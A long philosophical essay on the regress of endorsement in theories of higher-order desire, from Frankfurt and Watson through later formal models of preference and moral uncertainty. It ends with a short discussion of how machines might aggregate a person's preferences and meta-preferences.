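In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt tried to explain how someone can act on his own desire and still feel that something foreign is moving him. Watson reprinted the paper in *Free Will* (1982) with *Free Agency*, his 1975 criticism of it.

Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting it to be his will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but have no wish to take it. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons.

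He describes three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his struggle against it. He wants to take the drug and wants to refrain, but he also wants the desire to refrain to win. By forming that volition, he identifies with the desire to refrain and withdraws from the desire to take the drug. This is why he can sensibly claim that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, although the craving is literally his too.

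The wanton addict may feel the same conflict, but he does not care which desire wins. He may plan cleverly how to get the drug without ever considering whether he wants to be moved by his craving for it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would try to revive it. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Even so, Frankfurt thinks the addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the desire his own.

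All three take the drug, so someone who saw only that would infer the same revealed preference for each. If the theory is right, they differ in their second-order volitions.

### Jeffrey's rankings of rankings

Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences*, in The Journal of Philosophy (1974), gave the idea a logical form. He treated "prefers" as a word that joins two sentences, much as "and" does. The result is a new sentence, which can itself stand on either side of another "prefers". Let S mean that the smoker smokes this evening and A that she abstains. Her craving gives her the preference S ≻ A, and her wish to be rid of it gives her

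(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A).

These do not contradict each other, because one ranks ways of spending an evening and the other ranks preferences.

In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of a sentence is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability. Suppose the smoker values an evening of abstaining without a craving at 5, smoking at 3, and abstaining with a craving at 1. Tonight she has the craving, so she ranks smoking (3) above abstaining (1). But she would prefer to abstain only if the craving had gone, and then her evening would be worth 5. So she ranks preferring to abstain (5) above preferring to smoke (3).

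A preference does not gain authority just by being about another preference. In this example, both preferences come from the same three numbers, and the second-order one does not express a wiser part of her. Other second-order preferences may have a better claim to authority, for instance because they rest on a moral conviction, but then the authority comes from the conviction.

### The argument

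The regress argument starts by assuming that a desire is an agent's own only if it is endorsed, and that this endorsement can come only from a desire that is already her own.

1. A desire is the agent's own only if a higher-order desire endorses it, and that higher-order desire is itself the agent's own.
2. Every agent has desires of only finitely many orders.
3. Therefore, no desire is any agent's own.

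For example, suppose an addict has desires of three orders. He wants to refrain from the drug, he wants that desire to move him, and he is glad to have this second-order volition. Nothing endorses his gladness, so by the first premise it is not his own. His volition is therefore not endorsed by a desire that is his own, so it is not his own either, and the same is true of his wish to refrain. Adding higher orders does not change the result, because the highest desire would still lack endorsement.

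Almost nobody accepts the conclusion, so philosophers usually reject a premise. Rejecting the second premise is unpromising. Frankfurt sees no theoretical limit to the number of orders, but he thinks someone who kept refusing to identify with any desire until he had formed a higher one would be on the way to destroying himself as a person.

Even infinitely many orders of desire would not be enough to make a desire one's own. An addict might have an endless series of desires, each endorsing the one below. The first premise allows all of them to be his own, since each would then be endorsed by a desire that was his own. It also allows none of them to be his own, since every endorsement would then come from a desire that was not. The series is complete in both cases, so something else must determine whether his desires are his own.

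The simplest repair is to drop the words "and that higher-order desire is itself the agent's own". A desire then needs only a higher-order endorsement, and the series can stop at the second order. This is closer to what Frankfurt proposed, since he did not require the unwilling addict to endorse his own volition. But it raises Watson's 1975 question of why a person should care about his higher-order desires in particular. They are also desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. An addict could be as indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins as the wanton is to which of his cravings wins.

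This question is harder to avoid because Frankfurt places no restriction on why people form second-order volitions. He allows that someone may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. It is hard to see why a whim about one's cravings should represent the person when the cravings do not.

### When an infinite series is vicious

Some infinite series are unobjectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers. Every number has a successor, which is also a number and so has its own successor, but nobody objects to there being infinitely many numbers. An infinite series of past events, each causing the next, is more troubling because there is evidence that time had a beginning. A regress can therefore be objectionable because it requires infinitely many of something when there are probably only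 finitely many. A person's desires seem to be finite in this way, which is why the argument needs its second premise.

A series can also fail to provide what someone wanted from it. The encyclopedia's example is an account of what it means for a thing to have a property. Suppose someone says that an apple being red means that it is bound to redness. Being bound to redness is also something true of the apple, so the same account applies again, without end. The account does not help a person who didn't already understand statements like "the apple is red". But someone who understands them and wants to know what makes them true may not mind the series, because a single fact about the apple could make every statement in it true.

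In the second kind of case, whether the regress is harmless or vicious depends on which way the dependence runs. If Nora wants tea, it is true that she wants tea, true that this is true, and so on for ever. This series is harmless because all of it rests on her wanting tea. Compare a man who plans to pay his debt with money borrowed from a neighbour, who has to borrow it from her own neighbour, and so on. If none of them has any money of their own, adding more neighbours will not pay the debt. A regress of endorsements is vicious in the same way if each desire has to get its authority from the one above it.

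### Four demands that produce a regress

Discussions of the regress often run together several demands, which need different answers.

One demand is that a higher-order desire have authority. The unwilling addict disowns his craving because he wants a different desire to move him. But something must explain why this second-order volition represents him in a way the craving does not. If the explanation is that a third-order desire supports it, that desire's authority needs explaining too.

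A regress also arises for evidence about preferences. If an addict distrusts his first answer about what he wants and consults his second-order preferences, he learns about those by introspection too. He cannot use a third-order preference to check that report, because he would have to introspect again to find it. Each level also adds a chance of error. Suppose each of his reports is correct nine times in ten and the errors are independent. The chance that three reports are all correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and for ten reports it is about 35%.

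He may also want a reason to adopt a preference. If he prefers to be free of the craving because he prefers to be healthy, he can look for a reason to prefer health. Watson contrasts two views of where this search ends. On the view he associates with Hume, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want but not to determine what is worth wanting, so the search ends in a preference that has no further reason. On the view he associates with Plato, people can use reason to judge what is good, and that judgement can motivate them.

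Finally, a person may need a way to settle conflicts between preferences. A rule that higher-order preferences always take priority would settle a conflict between an addict's craving and his wish to be rid of it. It would not help if he wanted both to be free of his cravings and to stop fighting himself, because both preferences are second-order. Frankfurt says that someone who cannot resolve such a conflict may have no second-order volition and become a helpless bystander to whatever moves him. A third-order preference might settle the conflict, but third-order preferences can conflict too.

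The demand for authority produces the most clearly vicious regress, because each desire would have only the authority it received from the next. The demand for evidence is easier to meet, since a person can check his reports against something other than introspection, such as whether he signs a commitment contract. A conflict might end without a tie-breaker if higher levels of preference eventually stopped changing the result. Whether they would is a question for formal models.

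### A harder case than the addict

Most people agree that the unwilling addict's wish to refrain is more his own than his craving is, so he is an easy test for a theory. A man who has learned to be ashamed of a harmless desire is a harder test. Suppose that Martin's parents taught him that dancing is degrading. At his sister's wedding he badly wants to dance, but he wants that desire not to move him, and he wishes he did not have it. His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, yet many people would feel that his wish to dance is at least as much his own as the shame.

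Pointing out that Martin's parents conditioned him is not enough. In *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, a man called Hansel is easily distracted at work and uses conditioning to give himself a desire to concentrate. The article suggests that most people would call the new desire authentic. Hansel chose his conditioning and Martin did not, but hardly anyone chooses the upbringing that gives them their first values, including those they keep.

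The feeling that Martin's wish to dance reflects who he really is may not be good evidence either. Experiments by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe suggest that people tend to attribute the desires they approve of to a person's "true self". Anyone who sees nothing wrong with dancing may therefore attribute the wish to Martin's true self for that reason alone. Even so, a theory should explain what distinguishes him from the addict, or why nothing does.

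### Deciding, and being satisfied

Frankfurt foresaw the regress and argued that a person can end it without stopping at an arbitrary point. His example is a person who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he also wants to have that second-order volition, he can reply that the question does not arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt thinks it makes little difference whether we say the commitment implies an endless series of confirming desires or makes further questions pointless.

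If there is a series, it is harmless, because the commitment supports the higher orders and does not depend on them. But then the authority comes from the commitment rather than from the orders. Watson makes this point. If being decisive just means refusing to go any higher, it is arbitrary. If it means more than that, someone could commit himself directly to a course of action, such as staying off the drug, without forming a desire about his desires.

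Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, objects that a person cannot simply decide that no question remains. A discerning observer will see anything still unresolved or suspect, however decisive the person feels. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, finds Frankfurt's solution makeshift and compares it to Bertrand Russell's ban on the self-referring expressions that had produced paradoxes in set theory. He adds that a commitment no further reflection could challenge leaves little of the freedom Frankfurt wanted to explain.

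Piper's objection is strong against the demand for a reason but weaker against the demand to settle a conflict. Nora can settle where she will eat by deciding, but she can't settle whether the restaurant is any good by deciding. Similarly, the unwilling addict can settle which desire he will back, and so can Martin. If Martin decisively backs his shame, the theory implies that his wish to dance is foreign to him. Decisive commitment therefore settles conflicts for someone who manages it, but it doesn't explain why either man's commitment has authority or give him a reason for it.

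In later work Frankfurt relied less on decisions. In 1987 he compared the person who stops at a second-order desire with someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop when he is confident of the answer. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he said that a person identifies with a desire if he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has reflected on his condition and has no interest in changing it. Satisfaction is the absence of any tendency to change things, not a further desire or judgement, so nothing has to endorse it.

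This stops the regress more convincingly. The unwilling addict is satisfied with his wish to refrain but not with his craving. If Martin's shame bothers him and part of him would like to be rid of it, he is not satisfied with the shame, so it does not have full authority over him. Frankfurt's original theory could describe this only as a conflict among Martin's higher-order desires. But if Martin's parents instilled the shame so thoroughly that he has no interest in changing, the account again favors the shame over the dancing. A depressed person might also have no interest in changing, though Frankfurt could reply that this lack of interest does not come from reflection. The account explains why no further attitude is necessary, but only partly explains why contentment should confer authority, and it gives Martin no reason to prefer one of his desires to the other.

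### Values instead of higher orders

Watson replaces the distinction between lower-order and higher-order desires with one between wanting and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. He sees no value at all in injuring his opponent, rather than a small value outweighed by stronger reasons. His values are the principles and ends that he would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good and defensible life.

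Values also motivate people, but they are usually about what to do, not about desires. Someone deciding whether to take a job asks whether it is worth taking, not which of his existing desires he should act on. If he decides it is, he has a reason to want to act on his desire to take it. Second-order volitions therefore result from judgements about actions and have authority only because those judgements do.

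Watson answers the demand for authority by arguing that a person cannot step back from all his values at once, since he can reject one only on the basis of others. Without any values, he would have no point of view from which to judge. This avoids the regress because a person's values as a whole do not need a further value to approve of them. It also explains the unwilling addict, who judges that abstaining is better even while he takes the drug.

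The theory's implications for Martin depend on how he thinks about dancing. Watson recognises that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that sound like values. Someone may feel that divorce is wicked but see no justification for staying in his own marriage when he considers it. If Martin likewise finds nothing wrong with dancing when he thinks about it calmly, his shame is not one of his values. It moves him independently of his judgement, as hunger does. His wish to dance could even be the basis of a value. People value good food partly because they get hungry, and they would feel a loss if they stopped getting hungry. Martin may judge that he would lose something if he stopped wanting to dance.

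But Martin may have learned his lessons well enough to argue for them. Then the view that dancing is degrading is one of the principles he would defend in a cool moment, and part of the standpoint from which he judges his desires. Watson raised a similar problem in his 1982 introduction, where he asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, conditioned from birth, might have effective second-order volitions, and conceded that the same difficulty applied to his own theory. In a 1987 paper he also acknowledged that people sometimes wholeheartedly do what they do not judge best, so identification cannot always depend on values.

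The theory therefore meets the demand for authority for anyone whose values are more or less coherent. It also gives people reasons for many of their preferences, though a reason for a value can come only from other values. Under the theory, the addict's values express what he most wants better than his craving does, but conflicts between values remain unsettled. Watson accepts that some of these conflicts may be impossible to resolve, and suspects that someone whose values split too severely has no standpoint.

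### Stopping at the second order

David Lewis kept the two levels of desire and proposed that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Unlike Watson, he did not require a judgement that the thing is good. The unwilling addict desires the drug but does not desire to desire it, so he does not value it. Lewis did not require a third-order desire, because he was explaining what valuing is, not what gives it authority.

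Lewis's definition is harmless in itself, like the series of truths about Nora's tea, but it is arbitrary as an answer to the demand for authority. The smoker who is tired of wanting to quit desires to desire abstinence, but wishes she didn't have that second-order desire. By Lewis's definition she values abstinence, but the definition gives no reason to stop at the level that favours quitting rather than at the next one.

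However, Lewis distinguished what people value from what is actually a value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009, a reprint of a 1989 paper) counts something as a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which Lewis took to include imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. This helps with Martin, who currently desires not to desire to dance and therefore does not value dancing. If he could vividly imagine a life in which he danced at weddings and nobody minded, he might come to want to desire to dance. Dancing could then be a value he had failed to appreciate.

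Lewis gives Martin a possible reason to change his preferences without adding a third order. But the result depends on how imagination would affect him, and a man with enough shame might find the vivid picture even more degrading. The theory puts second-order desires above first-order ones by definition, but it does not cover conflicts between second-order desires.

### Policies

In papers from the 1990s onwards, Michael Bratman looked for authority in the way people organise their lives over time. He uses "policy" to mean a general intention that applies whenever a certain kind of situation comes up. Some policies concern which desires to treat as reasons. The unwilling addict might have a policy of giving his craving no weight when he decides what to do, even though he knows it will often move him anyway.

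Such a policy resembles a second-order volition, but Bratman thinks its authority comes from helping to make a person's life the life of one continuing agent. Plans and policies do this by linking what he decides on Monday with what he does on Friday. A passing wish about his cravings would not do this, even if it was second-order. The policy needs no higher policy to endorse it, but Bratman does require that it not conflict with the person's other policies of the same kind, a condition he adapted from Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction.

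Of the answers to Watson's question that keep higher-order attitudes, this may be the best, because it identifies something these attitudes do that cravings do not. Policies also settle many conflicts in advance, which is one reason to have them. The unwilling addict is a slight difficulty for this view, since he never manages to act on his policy, but he may still reason in accordance with it. He might throw away his supply or refuse to treat the craving as an excuse.

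Martin's case is much more difficult. If he has refused invitations for twenty years and chosen his friends and his church to suit his policy against dancing, that policy has done a great deal to hold his life together, so it has authority by Bratman's standard. One could accept this and say that Martin governs himself by a bad policy. That seems fair, but it leaves the demand for a reason unmet, because a person can be fully in charge of his life without having good grounds for the way he runs it.

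### Doing without endorsement

The remaining response denies that a desire needs endorsement to be the agent's own. Frankfurt himself says that both of the unwilling addict's desires are his in a literal sense, and a critic can hold that no deeper sense is needed. On this view, the addict's problem is that he cannot control one of his desires, not that the desire is foreign to him.

This view explains the addict's case less neatly. The willing addict's craving is equally irresistible, but the two men seem to differ in an important way. Someone who denies that endorsement is necessary can explain the difference by the men's other desires. The unwilling addict's craving interferes with nearly everything else he cares about, whereas the willing addict's fits in with the rest of his life. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed an idea of this kind in 1999, arguing that people deserve more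 praise or blame for an action when it comes from desires and beliefs that are well integrated with the rest of their character.

One of the best-known cases in this debate is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck has been taught that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but he fails to do so and condemns himself for it. On a theory that gives authority to higher-order desires or to considered judgements, his sympathy for Jim is an alien force that defeats him. Most readers think this sympathy shows what kind of boy he is, and they admire him for it. If they are right, a desire can express who someone is even when he disowns it.

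Martin's wish to dance can be his own for the same reason. But his shame is his own too, and after twenty years it may be better integrated than the wish. Rejecting the need for endorsement removes the first premise of the regress argument, so the regress never starts. But it gives Martin no reason to prefer one desire to the other, so it doesn't settle which he should act on.

| Answer | Authority | A reason for the preference | Conflict |
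|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's decisive commitment | Not explained | None | Settled if the person commits himself |
| Frankfurt's satisfaction | Partly explained | None | Settled if he has no interest in changing |
| Watson's values | Explained for a coherent set of values | Other values | Settled between values and cravings, not among values |
| Lewis's second-order desires | Not explained | What he would value under ideal conditions | Settled between levels by definition |
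| Bratman's policies | Explained by their role over time | None | Settled if his policies agree |
| No endorsement needed | Demand rejected | None | Not settled |

None of these answers meets the demand for evidence, because they explain what makes a desire count but not how a person can tell that he has such a desire. Someone in Martin's position still has to find out whether he is really committed or satisfied, or what he would say in a cool and honest moment. If he finds out by introspection, he can make the same mistakes he makes about any other desire. If he follows Byrne's procedure, for example, he might mistake his belief that he ought to be ashamed for a wish to be rid of his desire.

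Other people could check some of these answers more easily than others. A moment of decisive commitment may leave no trace, so an observer would have little beyond Martin's word for it. A policy, or a desire that is well integrated with the rest of his character, affects what he does over many years. His sister, who has seen him turn down every dance and then stay to watch until the band packs up, has evidence about both.

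## Formal models with many levels of preference

Simple arithmetic shows that higher levels of preference may or may not eventually stop changing the result of a conflict, depending on how each level acts on the one below.

### Two outlooks on work

As an illustration, suppose that Nora is deciding how much her work should count compared with her life at home. After a good week at the office she takes outlook A, and would give work a weight of 0.8 and home the other 0.2. After a weekend with her family she takes outlook B, and would give work only 0.4. She then has to decide how far to trust each outlook. Suppose she trusts A more the more she values work, so that if work currently has a weight of x, A gets a share of x and B gets 1 − x. At the next level, the weight of work is

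0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.4x.

She can use the new weight to decide again how far to trust each outlook, and so on. If she starts by caring only about work (x = 1), the weight falls to 0.8, then 0.72, then 0.688. If she starts by caring only about home, it rises to 0.4, then 0.56, then 0.624. Both series approach 2/3, which is the fixed point because 0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3. Each level removes 60% of the remaining distance, so after five levels the weight is within 0.01 of the fixed point wherever she began. The weights therefore converge on a definite answer even though there is no highest level.

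Now suppose that each outlook makes her favour the other. After a good week at the office she feels that she has neglected her family and would give work no weight at all, while after a weekend at home she is restless and would give it everything. The rule becomes

0 × x + 1 × (1 − x) = 1 − x.

If the weight starts at 1, it goes to 0, then back to 1, and so on forever. If it starts at 0.7, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.3. This rule also has a fixed point, at 1/2, but Nora's weight will be 1/2 only if it starts there.

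In general, if she would give work a weight of a on outlook A and b on outlook B, each level multiplies her distance from the fixed point by a − b. The series settles on the same answer from every starting point if a − b lies strictly between −1 and 1. Since weights run from 0 to 1, the only exceptions are the case of endless alternation (a = 0, b = 1) and the case where, on each outlook, she would give all the weight to that outlook's side (a = 1, b = 0). In the second case, her starting weight never changes.

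More complicated rules also lead to a single fixed point if each step brings any two weights closer together by at least some fixed proportion. Without that condition, there may be several fixed points. For example, Nora might exaggerate whichever side is ahead by replacing each weight x with 3x² − 2x³. A starting weight of 0.6 then becomes 0.648 and eventually approaches 1, while a starting weight of 0.4 becomes 0.352 and eventually approaches 0. A rule with a sudden jump may have no fixed point. If Nora gives work a weight of 1 whenever its current weight is below a half, and 0 otherwise, every weight changes at the next step.

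### A desire to be badly off

A jump of this kind causes trouble for the theory that a person's welfare at a given moment is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) discusses an objection he traces to Fred Feldman. Suppose a man who loathes himself is eating peanuts. His desire for peanuts has strength 5 and is satisfied. His only other desire, of strength 10, is to be badly off, meaning that he wants his welfare to be below zero.

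Assuming either that his desire to be badly off is satisfied or that it is frustrated leads to a contradiction. If it is satisfied, his welfare is 5 + 10 = 15, so he is not badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is 5 − 10 = −5, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

One reply is that nobody can have such a desire. If a desire is a disposition to act, it must sort possible situations into those the man would bring about and those he would not, and this desire cannot do that consistently. On this view, he may sincerely believe that he wants to be badly off, but he is wrong. Skow finds this hard to accept. If the man's desire for peanuts had a strength of 20, there would be no contradiction, because his welfare would be 10 and his desire to be badly off would be frustrated. But once he had eaten enough for his appetite to drop below 10, he would have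 to stop wanting to be badly off, although he would notice no change except in his appetite. The reply also rules out ordinary patterns of desire between two people. If Anna's only desire is that Ben be well off, and Ben's only desire is that Anna be badly off, the same contradiction follows, yet it is very odd to say that two people could not have these desires.

Skow's own reply is that desires can be satisfied to a degree. Suppose welfare can range from −20 to 20, and the desire to be badly off is fully satisfied at −20, fully frustrated at 20, and somewhere in between at other levels, in proportion. If W is the man's welfare, the degree of satisfaction is −W/20, and

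W = 5 + 10 × (−W/20) = 5 − W/2,

which gives W = 10/3. He is slightly well off, and his desire to be badly off is slightly frustrated. The contradiction disappears because the rule no longer jumps at zero. As long as satisfaction varies continuously with welfare, some level of welfare will be consistent with the desire. Nobody has to reach that level step by step, so it doesn't matter whether a series would converge on it.

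This reply still implies that nobody can have a desire that is completely satisfied just below zero and not satisfied at all at zero or above. Someone might protest that he has found exactly that desire by introspection. Skow doubts that people can learn by reflection how far different things would satisfy their desires. He points out that a desire can be satisfied without the person knowing it, so having a desire satisfied is different from feeling satisfied. That is plausible, but it means relying on a theory of welfare to correct a person's report of what he wants. A critic could equally well keep the report and reject the theory. People who think that welfare consists in pleasure, for instance, can easily accept that a man wants to be badly off.

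### People who are unsure at every level

A similar regress arises in moral philosophy. Someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism or Kant's ethics is correct could follow whichever she thinks more probable, or she could weigh the two against each other. But she may also be unsure which of these methods is right, how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. The economist Philip Trammell found conditions under which all this uncertainty still leads to a definite answer.

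One of his examples works equally well with a donor choosing between two charities. A new charity will do either one unit of good or none, with equal chances, and an established one is certain to do a third of a unit. The donor gives equal credence to two ways of valuing a risky gift. Under the first, its value is the average of what it might achieve. Under the second, which is more cautious, its value is the midpoint between that average and the worst case. The new charity is therefore worth 0.5 by the first method and 0.25 by the second. Since she doesn't know which figure to use, she treats them as two equally likely values and applies both methods again.

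| Level | Averaging | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The two gifts are therefore equally good, but she would never learn this by stopping after a few levels. At every finite level, averaging puts the new charity slightly ahead of the established one, and the cautious method puts it slightly behind.

Trammell's proof requires that the donor take only finitely many theories seriously at each level, and that each theory give every option a number on a shared scale. Wherever the numbers from the level below differ, each theory's own number must fall strictly between the highest and the lowest. If she also uses the same theories at every level, and small changes in the numbers they start from never produce large changes in their results, her numbers converge as in the table. Without these last two conditions,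 she may have to continue to levels that come after all the finite ones, which mathematicians can define but no donor can reach in practice.

He also explains what happens when a theory values gifts only by their worst or best case. Suppose a gift has a 99% chance of doing one unit of good and a 1% chance of doing none. The donor has 99% confidence in averaging and 1% in a theory that values every gift at its worst case. Averaging gives 0.99 at the first level, 0.99² at the second, and about 0.37 at the hundredth, and the figure keeps falling towards zero. So a theory she thinks is almost certainly false ends up determining the gift's value. If she also gives some credence to a theory that values every gift at its best case, the range of values never narrows.

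In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), Tarsney considers Trammell's result important but not a general solution. Popular theories do not meet its conditions. For example, following the most probable moral theory is not a compromise, and many moral theories do not assign numbers to options. Someone who took infinitely many theories seriously might not reach an answer even if every theory compromised.

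Tarsney instead concludes that at least one principle must apply to people whether or not they accept it. If every principle applied only to those who were sure of it, or who had a higher principle telling them what to do about their doubts, then a person with doubts at every level could never act rationally. He adds that any general theory of rationality will apply to people who reject it. The only way to avoid this would be to count an act as rational whenever someone thinks it is, but then nobody could be mistaken about rationality, and it would be unclear what beliefs about rationality were about.

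He chooses the principle that people should respond appropriately to what they believe about their reasons. He assumes for the sake of argument that this means multiplying the strength of each possible reason by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. A person has to do this even if she doubts it is the right method, so the regress stops at the second level.

Tarsney argues against the simpler view that stops at the first level and requires everyone to follow the true moral theory, whatever they believe. The main argument uses a case from a 2020 paper by Abelard Podgorski. An agent thinks two moral theories equally probable, and can choose either a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. The first theory values outcome one at 1 and outcome two at −2, and the second theory reverses these values. Under either theory, the risky option is worth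 −0.5 on average, so she should choose the safe one. But suppose she also knows that outcome one will happen only if the first theory is true, and outcome two only if the second is. The risky option is then certain to be worth 1. If she had to follow the true theory, she would have to choose the safe option, which she correctly knows to be worse.

### What carries over to preferences

Tarsney's argument that something must apply without endorsement carries over fairly directly. If a method of combining preferences counted only when the person preferred it, her preference for the method would need some authority first. Stopping the regress requires accepting at least one rule whose authority doesn't come from anyone preferring it. The calculation about Nora's work already contains such a rule, since she never chose to trust outlook A in proportion to x.

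Trammell's compromises are harder to transfer. His donor's figures all estimate how good it would be to give to the new charity, so when two of them disagree and neither is clearly better, it makes sense to choose a value in between. But Martin's wish to dance and his shame about it are not estimates of the same thing, unless there is a fact about how much dancing should matter to him and both are estimates of that. Someone who believes in such a fact can use Trammell's method, but someone who thinks there is nothing beyond a person's preferences has no obvious reason to compromise between them.

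The shared scale is also a strong assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that representing a person's values by numbers neglects the possibility that some values can't be compared. If Nora can't compare a promotion with an evening at home, there is no x.

Tarsney's principle also depends on beliefs about reasons, which are not preferences about preferences. Under this principle, the smoker should abstain if she believes she has most reason to abstain, which is close to Watson's view that authority comes from judgements of value. The principle does not give priority to a second-order desire as such, and it does not help her find out what she believes or wants. Tarsney develops the regress for an idealised agent with perfect introspective access to her own beliefs, but the experiments cast doubt on people's access to their preferences.

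### Deciding what a machine should serve

Designers who want a machine to serve someone must specify which of her preferences it should follow, and at which levels. Stuart Armstrong's theorem with Mindermann implies that the machine cannot work this out from behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong later proposed some. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the designers supply the definitions and the method of combining preferences, and the machine does most of the inferring.

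In *A theory of human values*, Armstrong starts from the small judgements people make in their own thinking, such as that one outcome is better than another or that an action was a mistake. These partial preferences include some that a person would have had in a slightly different situation, such as wanting sushi if he had walked past a sushi restaurant. Armstrong leaves out judgements made in abnormal conditions, because drugs or brain surgery can make people endorse almost anything. He also counts preferences about preferences and about how to combine them.

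The machine then weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it and adds up the weighted preferences. Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 6 and her concern for her health a weight of 4. If she wants her cravings to count for less, and holds that meta-preference strongly enough to halve their weight, the craving falls to 3 and her concern for her health outweighs it. A strong enough meta-preference could remove the craving altogether, or replace addition with another way of combining preferences.

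For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests a different calculation, in which the result stays close to the lowest score. If Nora wants to be both honest and kind, scores of 10 and 0 have the same total as 5 and 5, but the lowest score is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. This calculation therefore prevents the machine from making her perfectly honest and completely unkind. Armstrong admits that his choice of these two methods is somewhat arbitrary, as is the strength a meta-preference needs to change them. He is aiming for an adequate result and does not think there is a best one.

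In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, objected that many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". Martin is a mild example. His shame is a strong meta-preference, so the machine might delete his wish to dance and help him become the man his parents wanted. A person who was sure that nobody should ever question his religion or his party would cause more serious trouble. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the ordinary preferences, and he acknowledged the problem of meta-preferences that people hold confidently but out of ignorance. But Martin can't judge whether his is such a case, because he is confident, so the designer has to decide.

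Some people's meta-preferences may be partly self-correcting. In *Conditional meta preferences*, Armstrong notes that people often want to accept a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if pursuing it leads to disaster. If Martin opposes dancing only because he believes it ruins families, the machine could show him that it doesn't. But people also hold the opposite kind of condition. Armstrong's example is someone who would keep a belief despite strong evidence against it, but would drop it if most of his friends did.

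A meta-preference can also protect someone from his own bad forecasts. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong imagines wanting apples today and predicting that he will want them tomorrow, when he will actually be bored with them and want oranges. A machine that relied on his prediction would buy the wrong fruit for tomorrow. If he also wants to be free to follow his tastes as they change, the machine can wait until tomorrow to learn which fruit he wants. One reader expected much of people's inconsistency to be in their meta-preferences, which would make these a poor source of final answers.

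Abram Demski, another AI researcher, argues against fixing any level in advance. He thinks a machine should be uncertain about what a person values, about how to learn what she values, about how to judge ways of learning, and so on. People could correct it at any level. For example, they might suggest that her values are what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time, then point out that people who think for too long may go mad, and then comment on how the machine took account of that. Demski is looking for a single system that can also revise its own ways of revising, rather than one that works through the levels one by one.

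One of Demski's readers objected that such a system still needs fixed assumptions to run, so there must be something it cannot revise. Demski compared the system to a computer, whose fixed hardware places few limits on what its programs can do. This reply is fair, but he has described an aim rather than a working method. A machine that learned from Martin how to judge his preferences might also learn to judge them as his parents did, which is a new form of Wei Dai's objection.

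Robinson's *The AI-design regress* (2025) argues that AI designers face a regress similar to the one about moral uncertainty, and that existing ways of stopping that regress are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. Armstrong's proposal could be criticized as too arbitrary, and Demski's as too difficult to implement.

### Stability without authority

Even if a machine calculated a fixed point for someone's preferences, a different rule for revising her weights might have led to a different result. Nora's weight for work settles at 2/3 because she trusts outlook A in proportion to x. If she were warier of ambition and trusted it only in proportion to x², the same two outlooks would give a revised weight of 0.4 + 0.4x², which would settle at 1/2. To choose between 2/3 and 1/2, she would have to choose between the rules, and if she did so by asking which rule she preferred, the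 regress would start again.

A fixed point can also reward intolerance. Suppose that when Martin is ashamed, he thinks that only his shame should count, and would give it a weight of 1. When he is relaxed, he concedes that his parents had a point, and would give it 0.4. If he trusts each outlook as Nora first did, the weight of his shame goes from x to

1 × x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.6x.

Even if the weight on the shame starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.46, 0.68 and 0.81, and approaches 1. The series converges, but it leaves Martin's wish to dance with no weight. This happens only because he gives his relaxed view no weight when he is ashamed, just as the worst-case theory gave no weight to the alternatives in the case of the donor's gift. He could prevent it by giving the shame no weight when he is relaxed. Then every level would leave the weights unchanged, and the result would be whatever his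 upbringing had made it at the start.

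## Relying on intuition or setting it aside when reasoning about value

Most people who learn that Martin's weights settle on pure shame will feel that something has gone wrong. They are relying on an intuition, not on the arithmetic, because the series converges as it should. They would need another intuition to insist that the smoker's wish to quit should outrank her craving. How far they can trust these intuitions depends partly on what an intuition is evidence of.

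### What an intuition is evidence of

A moral realist thinks there are facts about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If leaving a child to drown seems obviously wrong to him, he takes this as evidence of such a fact, much as he takes a tomato's colour as evidence that it is ripe. A subjectivist thinks what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, perhaps after some of them have been corrected. For the subjectivist, the same intuition is evidence of what she values, so it resembles Nora's feeling that she wants the wine.

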